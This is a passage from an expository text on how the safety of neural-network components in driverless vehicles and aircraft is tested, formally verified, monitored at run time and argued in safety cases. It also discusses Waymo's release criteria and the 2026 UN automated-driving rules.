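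Suppose an assessor starts with all failure probabilities equally likely and wants 95% confidence that a protection system will handle its next 100 demands. The test takes 1,899 demands if there are no failures and 3,849 if there is one failure on record. An assessor who restarts the count after a fix will always finish sooner than one who keeps the failure on record, even if the failure came on the last demand of the original test. Keeping the failure on record is harsh on a maker whose repair worked, but it protects against a repair that did nothing, though not against one that introduced a worse fault.

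### What the count takes for granted

All these methods assume that the test cases resemble real use. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, express residual risk as the average failure rate over the situations the system will meet, but a tester can only average over the situations in the test. Suppose a system fails in one of every ten snowy scenes, and snow makes up 3% of its use. Its overall failure rate is then at least 3 in 1,000. If only 0.1% of the test scenes contain snow, and the system never fails in other scenes, it has a 74% chance of completing 3,000 test scenes without a failure, in which case the tester will certify a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

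The trials must also be independent. A set of 3,000 X-rays with ten images from each patient may contain little more information than 300 images, which would support a limit of only 1 in 100. Successive miles driven on one road in the same weather present the same problem. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to cases where assessors doubt that successive miles are independent. In its example, consecutive failures required more additional testing than the same number of failures spread out.

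Testing also depends on reviewers noticing failures. If they spot only half of a system's errors, 3,000 decisions with no observed failures show a failure rate below 1 in 500, not 1 in 1,000. Even with complete records, it can be difficult to judge whether a decision was an error. Salako and Muhammad point out that when a monitor makes a vehicle brake and no accident follows, this does not show that braking was necessary. An analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and may get it wrong.

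Statistical testing also assumes that neither the system nor its surroundings change. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, warns that each software update, perhaps weekly, could invalidate the miles driven before it as evidence. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many more miles a new version would need. If an assessor with their 90% starting belief has seen 69 million miles without a death, and is 99% sure that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs another 19 million miles. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed from the start.

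Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reject most statistical claims about software because they think a constant probability of failure is usually a fiction. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, then failed the next day. The example is a fair warning about faults that depend on the date or on stored data. It applies less to tests of a system that judges each photograph independently, although even 35,040 hours of testing on winter images would provide little evidence of how the system performs in summer.

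### A proposed certificate for neural networks

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a two-stage procedure for setting and testing a numerical threshold, which AI regulation mostly lacks. First, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and a range of disturbances that the system must withstand, such as glare or sensor noise. A tester then estimates the system's failure rate with two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, which need only the system's outputs.

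RoMA examines one input at a time, for example a photograph of a pedestrian:

1. It creates many randomly disturbed copies of the photograph, within the permitted range.
2. It runs the network on each copy and records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong answer.
3. It tests whether these confidence values follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, it rescales them and tests again.
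4. It uses the fitted curve to calculate how often a wrong answer's confidence would exceed a chosen level, which counts as a failure.

gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of photographs that the network classifies correctly, and averages the results. It then adds a margin for sampling error, using a result called Hoeffding's inequality. The system earns its certificate if the average plus the margin is no more than δ.

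Levy and Perl cite an earlier comparison of RoMA with an exact method on ACAS Xu, a set of 300-neuron networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. The exact method took hours to divide the input space into regions and count the unsafe ones. RoMA came within 1% of the exact probabilities in under 16 minutes. In another comparison, on a language model reading text with typing errors, RoMA estimated that 94.44% of disturbed inputs were safe, close to the true figure of 94.61%, even though the data were not normally distributed.

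These are good results for failure rates of a few per cent, but they are not evidence that the method works at 10^-9 per hour, the limit Levy and Perl use in their main example, an automatic braking system. An error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as 10^-9. The braking example illustrates the procedure but includes no measurements.

The certificate depends on the far tail of the fitted curve, where the curve is least reliable. On a normal distribution, a probability of 10^-9 lies six standard deviations from the mean, far beyond anything in an ordinary sample. Suppose one disturbed copy in 10,000 makes the network fail completely, while the other copies follow a normal curve that puts failure at 10^-9. A sample of 1,000 copies has a 90% chance of including none of the failing ones. RoMA would then report a failure rate 100,000 times too low. Levy and Perl acknowledge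 that the sampling can overlook a narrow but catastrophic weakness.

If the values are not normally distributed even after rescaling, the authority may narrow the range of disturbances until they are. Levy and Perl propose that the certificate list the disturbances it excludes. But narrowing the range this way means the authority chooses which conditions to certify for mathematical convenience, even though the vehicle will have to drive in all of them.

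Hoeffding's inequality has a different weakness. It does not assume normality, but it needs enormous samples. To estimate an average between 0 and 1 to within a margin m, with a probability α of being wrong, it requires

n = ln(2/α) / (2m²)

A margin of 0.001 at 95% confidence requires about 1.8 million photographs, roughly 600 times as many as a test with no failures needs to establish a limit of 0.001. Levy and Perl say that a developer can calculate in advance the sample needed for a margin of 10^-9 at 99% confidence, but they don't give the figure, which is about 2.6 × 10^18 photographs. At a million photographs per second, the test would take 84,000 years. The inequality covers only the error from sampling photographs, not any error in the fitted curves.

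Even a perfect calculation would not establish whether the car brakes in time. Randomly disturbing existing photographs does not produce a pedestrian in an unfamiliar costume or one half hidden by a van. Because gRoMA starts only from photographs that the network classifies correctly, a detector that misses 5% of pedestrians in clear conditions could still get a certificate for the other 95%. The units also differ, since RoMA estimates failures per disturbed image and the limit is per hour of driving.

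The first stage of the proposal is sounder because an authority must state publicly, before the test, how many failures are acceptable, and anyone can later repeat the test against the same number. This stage doesn't depend on RoMA. For example, an authority could set a limit of one missed case in 1,000 for a screening program. An outside tester could check that limit with about 3,000 independent cases of the disease drawn from ordinary clinics, provided the program missed none of them.

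## Verifying by scenarios, simulation and formal proof

Most of the miles a car drives are uneventful, so testers learn little about rare crashes from each one. They learn faster if they choose which situations to test, or if they simulate dangerous situations more often than they really occur and correct the result for the difference. For some properties of a neural network, a mathematical proof can replace testing.

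### Testing by scenario

A scenario is a short stretch of traffic, such as a car cutting in from the next lane. Engineers collect scenarios from recorded driving, crash databases and analysis of what could go wrong. PEGASUS, a German research project that ended in 2019, described them at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a plain sentence, such as "a slower car cuts in". A logical scenario lists the parameters, such as the closing speed and the gap, with a range for each and ideally a probability distribution. A concrete scenario gives every parameter one value, so a tester can run it. Ten parameters with five values each make almost ten million concrete scenarios, so testers usually run only a sample.

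To estimate risk from the results, the tester multiplies how often each scenario occurs by the probability that the system crashes in it, then adds up the products. The following figures are invented.

| Scenario | Occurrences per hour | Crashes per occurrence | Crashes per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car cuts in | 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 |
| A pedestrian steps out from behind a van | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
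| Lost cargo lies in the lane | 0.0005 | 1 in 100 | 5 |

The total is 8 crashes per million hours. Lost cargo occurs only once in 2,000 hours but causes more than half of the crashes. If its true frequency is four times the recorded one, the total rises to 23. A tester who ran each scenario equally often and reported only the pass rate would get 99.7%, which has no clear relation to crashes per hour. Results within a scenario also need to be weighted by frequency. Most cut-ins are gentle, so a tester who tries all closing speeds equally often has to give the violent ones less weight.

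The European Commission's 2022 rules for driverless vehicles set a minimum list of scenarios for approval tests on tracks and roads. In some, a dummy pedestrian crosses at 5 km/h or a dummy cyclist at 15 km/h. In another, the vehicle must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid. The approval authority chooses the combinations of speed, target and road curvature, which makes it harder for a maker to tune the vehicle to the test. The rules require "sufficient test coverage" but give no figure for it.

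A maker that has tested every scenario in its catalogue may still have missed some that occur on the road. The catalogue alone gives no information about what is missing, but analysts can use the records behind it to estimate how likely a new type of event is, with a method that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's. If they sort N recorded events into types, and n of those types have occurred exactly once, the probability that the next event is of a new type is roughly n/N.

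Suppose analysts have sorted 100,000 events into 300 types, 40 of which occurred only once. The next event then has about a 0.04% chance of being a new type. A vehicle that meets one event per hour would meet a new type about every 2,500 hours. If one in 1,000 of those encounters killed someone, scenarios missing from the catalogue would cause 4 × 10^-7 deaths per hour, four times the Commission's indicative limit for all causes together.

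The estimate depends on how finely the analysts divide events. If they classify a cyclist carrying a ladder as just a "cyclist", they will find few new types of event, even though the ladder may cause the vehicle to make an error. The Commission evidently expects the list of scenarios to be incomplete, because it requires manufacturers to report newly identified safety-relevant scenarios after approval.

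### Simulating rare events more often

Scenario weights correct for the tester's choice of situations. Importance sampling applies the same idea to every random event in a simulation. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the simulation, and let f(x) be 1 if the system crashes and 0 if it does not. After n simulated drives, the estimated crash rate is

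(1/n) × Σ f(x_i) × p(x_i)/q(x_i)

The likelihood ratio, p/q, is the weight given to each simulated crash. If the simulator produces a situation 5,000 times as often as it occurs in reality, each crash in that situation counts as one five-thousandth of a crash.

Suppose a violent cut-in happens in one of every 10,000 drives, and the system crashes in a tenth of those drives and in no others. Its true crash rate is then 1 in 100,000, and an ordinary simulation of 1,000 drives would have a 99% chance of producing no crashes. If the tester makes the cut-in happen in half of all simulated drives, each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 500 of the 1,000 drives then include the cut-in and about 50 end in a crash, so the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00001, which matches the true rate. The standard error is about 14% of that rate. An ordinary simulation would need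 around 5.3 million drives to be as precise.

The method works only if the tester knows which situations are dangerous. Suppose the system also crashes in one of every 50,000 drives without a violent cut-in, perhaps because of low sun. The true rate is then 3 in 100,000. Only about 500 of the simulated drives have no violent cut-in, so there is a 99% chance that none of them includes such a crash. In that case the tester would report a third of the true rate, and the standard error would not reveal the mistake.

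Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues reported the best-known experiment of this kind in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They started with a model of normal traffic based on recorded driving, then trained an AI to decide when a surrounding vehicle should do something dangerous and what it should do.

A drive involves many vehicles making many decisions, and its weight is the product of the likelihood ratios for all those decisions. If the simulator altered every decision, the weights would vary too much for the estimate to be useful. The trained AI therefore leaves traffic normal except at a few critical moments. These moments are so rare that an AI learning by trial and error would get almost no useful feedback from ordinary training data. The method is called "dense" because it removes the uneventful moments from the training data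 and joins the critical ones together.

Researchers tested a real automated car among simulated vehicles on a motorway track and an urban track. Their method measured the crash rate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary sampling. Kalra and Paddock calculated that assessing the rate of road deaths would take 275 million miles of driving. If the 100,000-fold speedup applied there, it would take 2,750 miles.

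That speed-up applies only to measuring the crash rate in the modelled traffic. If the model underestimates how often drivers cut in violently, p and every weight are wrong. He and colleagues, including Feng and Liu, warn that simulation can seriously understate risk because the simulated vehicle and surroundings differ from the real ones. They separate conditions that do not depend on the vehicle, such as the weather, from behaviour that responds to the vehicle. Pedestrians who learn that a robotaxi always stops may start to walk out in front of it, and no recording of human drivers would show this. He and colleagues suggest assuming the worst behaviour that law and common knowledge make plausible. This cautious approach gives a bound on the risk rather than an estimate of it.

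### Assessing the simulator

The European Commission requires an authority approving a driverless vehicle to carry out or witness physical tests, rather than rely on simulation alone. The manufacturer must also show that its simulator is credible. The credibility assessment covers what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle's operating domain.

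The maker first checks the program for errors, where possible by comparing its output with exact solutions, and estimates the effect of rounding. It then varies the simulator's parameters to find which affect the results most. Next, it runs the same scenarios in simulation and in reality and compares them on measures such as the detection rate, the vehicle's position over time or the moment when braking starts. Finally, it works out how uncertain the simulated results are and adds a safety margin.

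If the simulated stopping distance is always within 0.5 m of the distance measured on a track, a vehicle that stops 0.3 m short of a pedestrian in simulation might hit the pedestrian in reality. The maker should therefore count a simulated test as a pass only if the vehicle stops more than 0.5 m short.

The maker chooses the tolerance and has to justify it for the purpose of the test. It records all of this in a "simulation handbook". The authority reviews the handbook and may run its own physical tests. The main weakness is extrapolation, because the Commission requires enough comparisons to ensure that the simulator will "perform in the same manner" outside the scenarios compared, and no finite set of comparisons can guarantee that. Importance sampling makes this worse by concentrating on rare, dangerous situations, for which real data are scarcest. A model of the camera is also much harder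 to check than a model of the brakes, because a simulated street can look convincing to a person and still lack the reflections that would confuse a neural network.

The new UN rules on automated driving similarly require test environments, including virtual ones, to meet "strict credibility criteria" (UN News, 2026). According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, validation combines simulation with track and road tests, and the draft relies on safety assurance instead of explicit performance figures. The rules can therefore require a credible simulator without specifying how low a crash rate it must show. UN drafters are also preparing guidance on assessing simulators. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a May draft that explains the requirements without adding obligations.

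### Proving what a network does

A formal proof covers every case in a region of inputs, whereas even a perfect simulator runs one case at a time. The claim usually has the form "for every input in this region, the output stays within this set". A program called a verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in the region whose output falls outside the set. If it can show that none exists, it has proved the claim.

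A tiny network illustrates how this works. It has one input, x, between −1 and 1, and two neurons of a common type called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. One neuron receives x, the other receives −x, and the output y is the sum of their results. An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method tracks the range of each number through the network. Each neuron's result lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This doesn't prove the claim, because the method ignores that the two neurons cannot both reach 1 for the same x.

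Bound propagation limits each neuron's result with straight-line functions of the input instead of fixed ranges. For x between −1 and 1, the first neuron's result is at most (x + 1)/2 and the second's is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these limits, x cancels out and y is at most 1, which proves the claim.

In larger networks the lines are often too loose, so the verifier splits the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. In the example, it could treat positive and negative x separately. One neuron outputs 0 in each half, so even the simple ranges show that y is at most 1. Each split can double the number of cases, and a network with 300 ReLU neurons could in principle need 2^300 of them, but good bounds settle most cases long before that.

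This field became known through the neural networks of ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system on which researchers also tested RoMA. Its developers replaced a very large table of turn advice with 45 small networks. The inputs are five numbers that describe the encounter, such as the distance to the other aircraft and both speeds. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a solver called Reluplex to check ten properties of these networks. One property is that the network does not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Some checks took days and some never finished, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

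Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Levy and Perl conclude that formal proof is impractical beyond a few thousand neurons, but the latest competition results no longer support a limit that low. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The following table shows some of its results.

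| Networks | Problems | Claim proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifier for small photographs (TinyImageNet) | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Classifiers trained to be provable, mostly hard cases | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

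The ACAS Xu problems that once took days now have a time limit of about two minutes each, and three verifiers solved all of them. The properties were false in 47 of the 186 cases, and each counterexample gives engineers an exact encounter to examine. For the traffic sign networks, in most cases the verifier found small changes to the image that altered the network's answer, and it never proved that no such change existed.

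Networks are easier to verify if developers train them for it, but this training makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that classify small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection. One test covered every change of up to 2 steps, on a scale of 255, in each colour value of a photograph. One network classified 83.5% of the original photographs correctly, and the verifier could prove that 66.0% would still be classified correctly after any such change. With changes of up to 8 steps, another network's figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of these photographs correctly, so a developer may have to choose between a network that makes fewer mistakes and one that is easier to verify.

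A verifier can also be wrong. The organisers counted one answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from another established tool, NeuralSAT, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, solved 3,108 problems and had no such answers. Because verifiers can make these errors, a result from one verifier is weaker than the word "proof" suggests. The organisers eventually want to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, which would matter more to a regulator than a few extra solved problems.

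### From the network to the world

A proof about ACAS Xu starts from the five numbers that the network receives. If a sensor reports the other aircraft at twice its true distance, the proof still holds, but the advice may be wrong. The ten properties also concern single pieces of advice, so to show that two aircraft stay apart, engineers have to analyse a sequence of advice and how both aircraft move.

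ACAS Xu is still an unusually favourable case, because its inputs are physical quantities that an engineer can use to define a condition such as "straight ahead and approaching". Nobody can define the set of all images that show a pedestrian, so most proofs about image classifiers start from one photograph and cover only small changes to its pixels. In one competition benchmark, the changes correspond to moving the camera by about a hundredth of a millimetre. The winner proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 claims. Such proofs help rule out erratic behaviour, but they do not show that the classifier works from a very different camera position.

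Another benchmark uses a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. A second network, placed in front of the first, generates the camera image from the aircraft's position and heading plus two numbers for other visual variation. A verifier can then check a range of positions instead of a range of pixel values. Nine verifiers solved all 60 of the benchmark's problems. The proofs cover only images that the second network can produce, so they do not apply to wet runways if it cannot generate images of them.

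A proof may also fail to hold on the computer that runs the network, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while chips round numbers. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers have since specified a reference environment, but an aircraft or car has its own chip. A proof is therefore strongest when the verifier accounts for rounding and the property holds by a margin much larger than the rounding error.

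None of this gives a failure rate. A proof for 1,000 photographs covers infinitely many images near them, but the share of real inputs it covers may be practically zero. Engineers would still need to know that share to derive a rate per hour.

### A simple monitor over a complex component

If a learned component is too complex to verify, engineers can instead verify a simpler component that limits what it does. A run-time monitor checks each planned action against a rule and hands control to a simple fallback, such as braking, if the action breaks the rule. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this arrangement in 2001 under the name Simplex.

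For a driverless shuttle, the rule might let the learned component drive only while the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead is greater than

v × ρ + v²/(2β)

Here v is the speed, β is the braking deceleration in m/s², and ρ is the time until the next check plus the delay before the brakes take effect. At 10 m/s, with β = 6 and ρ = 0.3 seconds, the distance is 3 + 8.3 = 11.3 m. It then follows from simple mechanics that the shuttle can stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. This proof covers a few lines of code instead of millions of parameters. It holds whatever the learned component does, provided the shuttle cannot speed up between checks, the road allows full braking, and the sensor measures the distance correctly.

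With the monitor in place, the learned component does not have to meet the safety target alone. Suppose the component makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor misses one such mistake in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in ten million hours, or 10^-7 per hour. Testers could support these limits with about 30,000 failure-free hours for the component and 3,000 staged mistakes that the monitor catches, instead of 30 million failure-free hours for the whole vehicle.

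It is hard to make the monitor fail independently of the component if both depend on the same sensor. If one in 100 of the component's mistakes happens in fog that also makes the monitor fail, they fail together at least once in a million hours, which is ten times too often. The monitor therefore needs its own perception. A laser scanner can measure the distance to an object without recognising what it is. This keeps the monitor simple, but the monitor may also stop the shuttle for steam or a drifting plastic bag. If it has to tell a bag from a child, it probably needs a learned component too, which reintroduces the problem engineers wanted to avoid.

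A monitor that checks ten times a second and wrongly intervenes once in a million checks will brake needlessly about every 28 hours. In a fleet of 1,000 vehicles, that is 36 needless stops per hour of operation, and each could throw a standing passenger to the floor or cause a rear-end crash. Engineers can loosen the rule to reduce these stops, but the monitor will then miss more real dangers. The approach also requires a safe fallback, such as stopping, which a shuttle can usually do but an aircraft in flight cannot.

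### Learned components in aviation

Aviation has used monitors and backups for decades, and the standards organisation ASTM has published a practice, F3269, for limiting complex aircraft functions at run time. Fitting learned components into DO-178, the rules for ordinary airborne software, is harder. Developers must be able to trace the code back to requirements, and nobody can do this for an individual parameter in a trained network.

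The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed "learning assurance" to fill the gap. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA asks developers for evidence about the training data, the training process and how well the network performs on new inputs. It accepts that developers may not be able to explain a network fully, and expects them to limit the remaining risk in other ways. A monitor is an obvious candidate. The paper covers systems that assist people or work with them in a team, but not systems that make decisions without human oversight. In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in aviation and invited comments.

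EUROCAE, a European body that writes aviation standards, and its American counterpart SAE International formed a joint working group in 2019. The group has drafted a process standard for learned components, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In a 2024 roadmap, the FAA called for introducing such components gradually, starting with uses where a failure would do less harm.

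Formal proof may supply part of the evidence. EASA and the avionics company Collins Aerospace published a joint report on it in 2023. Collins also contributed a competition benchmark of networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part, such as a bearing, will last. Verifiers check properties such as whether the estimates stay stable when sensor readings change slightly and whether they fall in the expected range. In 2026 seven verifiers solved all 62 problems, proving 45 claims and finding counterexamples to 17. These are modest claims about an advisory function, which suits the current stage of aviation guidance. EASA's concept paper assumes that training ends before approval, so it does not cover a component that keeps learning in service.

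## Safety cases, audits and conformity assessment

The maker of a driverless vehicle may have crash rates from a simulator, results from a test track, a proof about one small network and hundreds of pages of hazard analysis. No single piece of evidence is enough to establish whether the vehicle is safe enough, and nobody can simply add the pieces up. For road vehicles, a safety case is the usual way to get from this mixed evidence to a yes-or-no decision.

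### A safety case for one hazard

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three basic elements of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence, such as test results, establishes facts. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. A careful author also lists assumptions, as well as rebuttals, which are reasons the claim could be false despite the evidence.

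One hazard for a hypothetical driverless shuttle is driving off with a passenger's hand or clothing caught in the door. A camera with a learned component checks the doorway, and a pressure-sensitive strip on the door edge backs it up. Either can stop the shuttle from leaving.

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The shuttle drags someone at most once in 10 million departures. |
| Argument | Something is caught in the door at one departure in 1,000, so the camera and the strip may both miss at most one obstruction in 10,000. They achieve this if each misses at most one in 100. |
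| Evidence | Testers staged 300 obstructions for the camera and 300 for the strip, without a miss. Two weeks of video from one site show how often things get caught. |
| Assumptions | The two devices fail independently, and the staged obstructions resemble real ones. |
| Rebuttal | A thin bag strap may be invisible to the camera and too soft for the strip to feel. |

The acceptance threshold is the figure in the claim, one dragging in 10 million departures. A regulator or the maker has to choose this figure, because nothing further down the table justifies it. Each device's validation target is derived from the threshold in the argument, and 300 trials without a miss are enough to support a miss rate limit of one in 100 at 95% confidence.

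The rebuttal could invalidate the whole case. If one obstruction in 50 is a thin strap and both devices always miss straps, they jointly miss at least 2% of obstructions, 200 times the limit. Trials with arms and coat sleeves would not reveal this. The maker can fit a more sensitive strip and run 300 more trials with straps, but someone may then think of another untested object, such as the lead of a dog that is still outside. Trials cannot show that the list of objects is complete, so an assessor has to judge when the search has gone far enough. The assessor also has to judge the video, because if scarves double the rate of obstructions in winter, a shuttle whose devices only just meet their targets will exceed the threshold, even though neither device has changed.

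Lee and colleagues argue that learned components make this method harder to apply, because engineers traditionally start from a precise specification and known failure modes, whereas AI developers discover much of what a system does after training it. When there is no stable right answer, developers often claim instead that a system is "no worse than baseline". The baseline is often a human process or an older program that nobody certified, so even a sound comparison can prove little about safety.

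### The UN rules of June 2026

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted safety-case requirements for automated driving in two parallel texts, UN Regulation No. 185 under a 1958 treaty and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 under a 1998 treaty. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, countries in the 1958 treaty accept each other's approvals without further checks. The 1998 treaty, which includes the United States, Canada and China, does not provide for mutual recognition.

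Regulation No. 185, which applies to cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries on 30 July, and the regulation stands unless more than a fifth of the 62 members (at least 13) object within six months.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, reviewed the January draft of the GTR clause by clause. Its comments show how manufacturers' duties match the checks that authorities carry out.

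| What the maker has to provide | What the authority does |
|---|---|
| A safety management system, meaning procedures for controlling risk within the company and among its suppliers | Audits the system |
| Credible test environments: simulation, test tracks and public roads | Assesses the environments |
| A safety case with a system description, a safety concept, and claims, arguments and evidence | Assesses the case, and may run its own confirmatory tests |

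The safety management system covers the vehicle's whole life, from development to use on the road, and Sidley notes that both internal and external auditors must examine it periodically. These audits check whether the company has a sound way of finding hazards, not how well the vehicle drives. The draft's simulation requirements extend to the qualifications of individual staff, which the Alliance considers far too detailed. The draft also requires an independent review of the safety case, but the Alliance complains that the draft does not specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company or what the reviewer has to know.

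The requirements for driving itself are mostly qualitative. One is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". The Alliance calls this unachievable because sensors get blocked and vehicles need distance to stop. Taken literally, the rule is stricter than any permitted failure rate, because it doesn't allow the ADS to cause any collisions. No test can show that an ADS will never cause one, so in practice an authority has to judge whether the manufacturer's argument is convincing.

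According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said that the drafts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The document gives no reason for this, but one likely reason is that nobody had suitable criteria. The Alliance quotes the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety agency, as saying that the data, methods and metrics for such standards "do not yet exist". Another likely reason is that the text had to suit countries with very different approval systems, which can agree on a duty to justify safety more easily than on a crash rate.

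### The meaning of "unreasonable risk"

The draft regulation's central principle, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), is that the system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. The drafters set no numerical threshold for either requirement. ISO 26262, the car electronics standard, defines unreasonable risk as risk that people judge unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts". This definition refers to a value judgement but does not specify what level of risk is acceptable.

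The American statute on vehicle safety also uses the term "unreasonable risk". Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, points out that NHTSA decides what the term means mainly by using its powers over defects and vehicles that don't meet a standard. An American manufacturer may therefore learn that a risk was unreasonable only when the agency seeks a recall. Under Regulation No. 185, an authority has to judge whether the risk is unreasonable before the first sale.

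The drafting group has been arguing about how its guidance on the rules should describe when a performance problem after sale counts as an unreasonable risk that the maker has to report. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed in May that a problem should count only if an analysis of its frequency and severity shows that it presents an unreasonable risk. The warning signs listed in the guidance would be examples to consider, not enough to establish such a risk by themselves. Another proposal, UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would delete two of the signs (a reduction in safety margins and exceeding "overall hazard exposure thresholds") and soften "suggests" to "could suggest".

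Suppose an update makes a fleet pass cyclists at one metre instead of one and a half, and no accident has followed. If a reduced safety margin is a recognised sign of unreasonable risk, the maker has good reason to report the change at once. Under SAE's wording, the maker would first analyse how often the close passes happen and how much harm they could cause, and might conclude that it has nothing to report.

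SAE has a point, because a warning sign is not proof and trivial reports could overwhelm authorities. But its definition is circular, since a problem is an unreasonable risk if it presents an unreasonable risk. The maker would also do the analysis that determines whether the authority is told of the problem. Deleting the reference to exposure thresholds would remove one of the few places where the guidance could have included a number. The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

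Countries also have to decide whose risk to consider. In May an expert from Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". Some experts wondered whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question.

### How Waymo decides that a release is ready

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo makes the same decision internally, judging each new release by twelve criteria.

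| Criterion | What Waymo examines | Form of the target |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse | Risk targets, and the share of analyses completed |
| Cybersecurity | How easily attackers could succeed, and with what effect | Risk rating |
| Verification and validation | Tests attached to each requirement | Pass or fail, with a risk rating for requirements not passed |
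| Collision avoidance testing | Simulated conflicts that other road users start | Minimum scores against a model driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles, by severity | Comparison with a human rate |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded vehicles and slow driving | Target rates |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law | Minimum scores and target rates |
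| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and others | Mainly qualitative judgement |
| High severity | Scenarios that could cause serious injury | Coverage, performance and qualitative judgement |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, by their worst plausible effect | All relevant bugs dealt with |
| Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour | Risk rating, with deadlines for open issues |
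| Field safety | New hazards in service | Continuous monitoring and review |

Four criteria compare the vehicle's driving directly with a numerical target: collision avoidance, predicted collisions, impeded progress and traffic rules. Several others include numbers that mostly measure whether staff have finished a task, such as the share of hazard analyses completed. Favarò and colleagues publish none of the targets, and in one place they write ">X%" where a figure would go. They say industry and regulators will need to agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after settling which metrics to use.

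Waymo has no formula for combining the twelve results. Favarò and colleagues call the final step a "qualitative aggregation" and say that no criterion dominates the others, although single events have blocked releases. The specialist responsible for each method recommends targets and reports on the release. A committee of senior leaders then drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board approves the targets beforehand and the release afterwards. Separately, Waymo uses its safety case to document and challenge the methods behind these decisions, with the aim of showing that applying them consistently will keep risk acceptable.

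The Safety Board can also approve a release with restrictions, such as a ban on driving in dense fog, a gradual rollout or a cap on total mileage. Suppose the company knows only that a release will cause between 0.01 and 0.1 serious collisions per million miles. Over 50 million miles, it should expect up to five. With a cap of one million miles, it should expect at most 0.1, and it can learn more about the true rate during those miles. The cap limits total harm but does not reduce the risk to a pedestrian who encounters one of the vehicles.

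The twelve criteria are much clearer than the UN rules about what a maker can measure. But an outsider could not tell from the paper whether a given release should have passed.

### Who gives the answer

The answer also depends on who gives it, and when. Lawyers call the formal procedure conformity assessment.

| Route | Who decides | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, internal control | The provider | Before sale |
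| EU AI Act, notified body | An outside body that a national authority has designated | Before sale |
| Vehicle type approval | A government approval authority | Before sale |
| American vehicle rules | The maker, though NHTSA can later investigate | Before sale |

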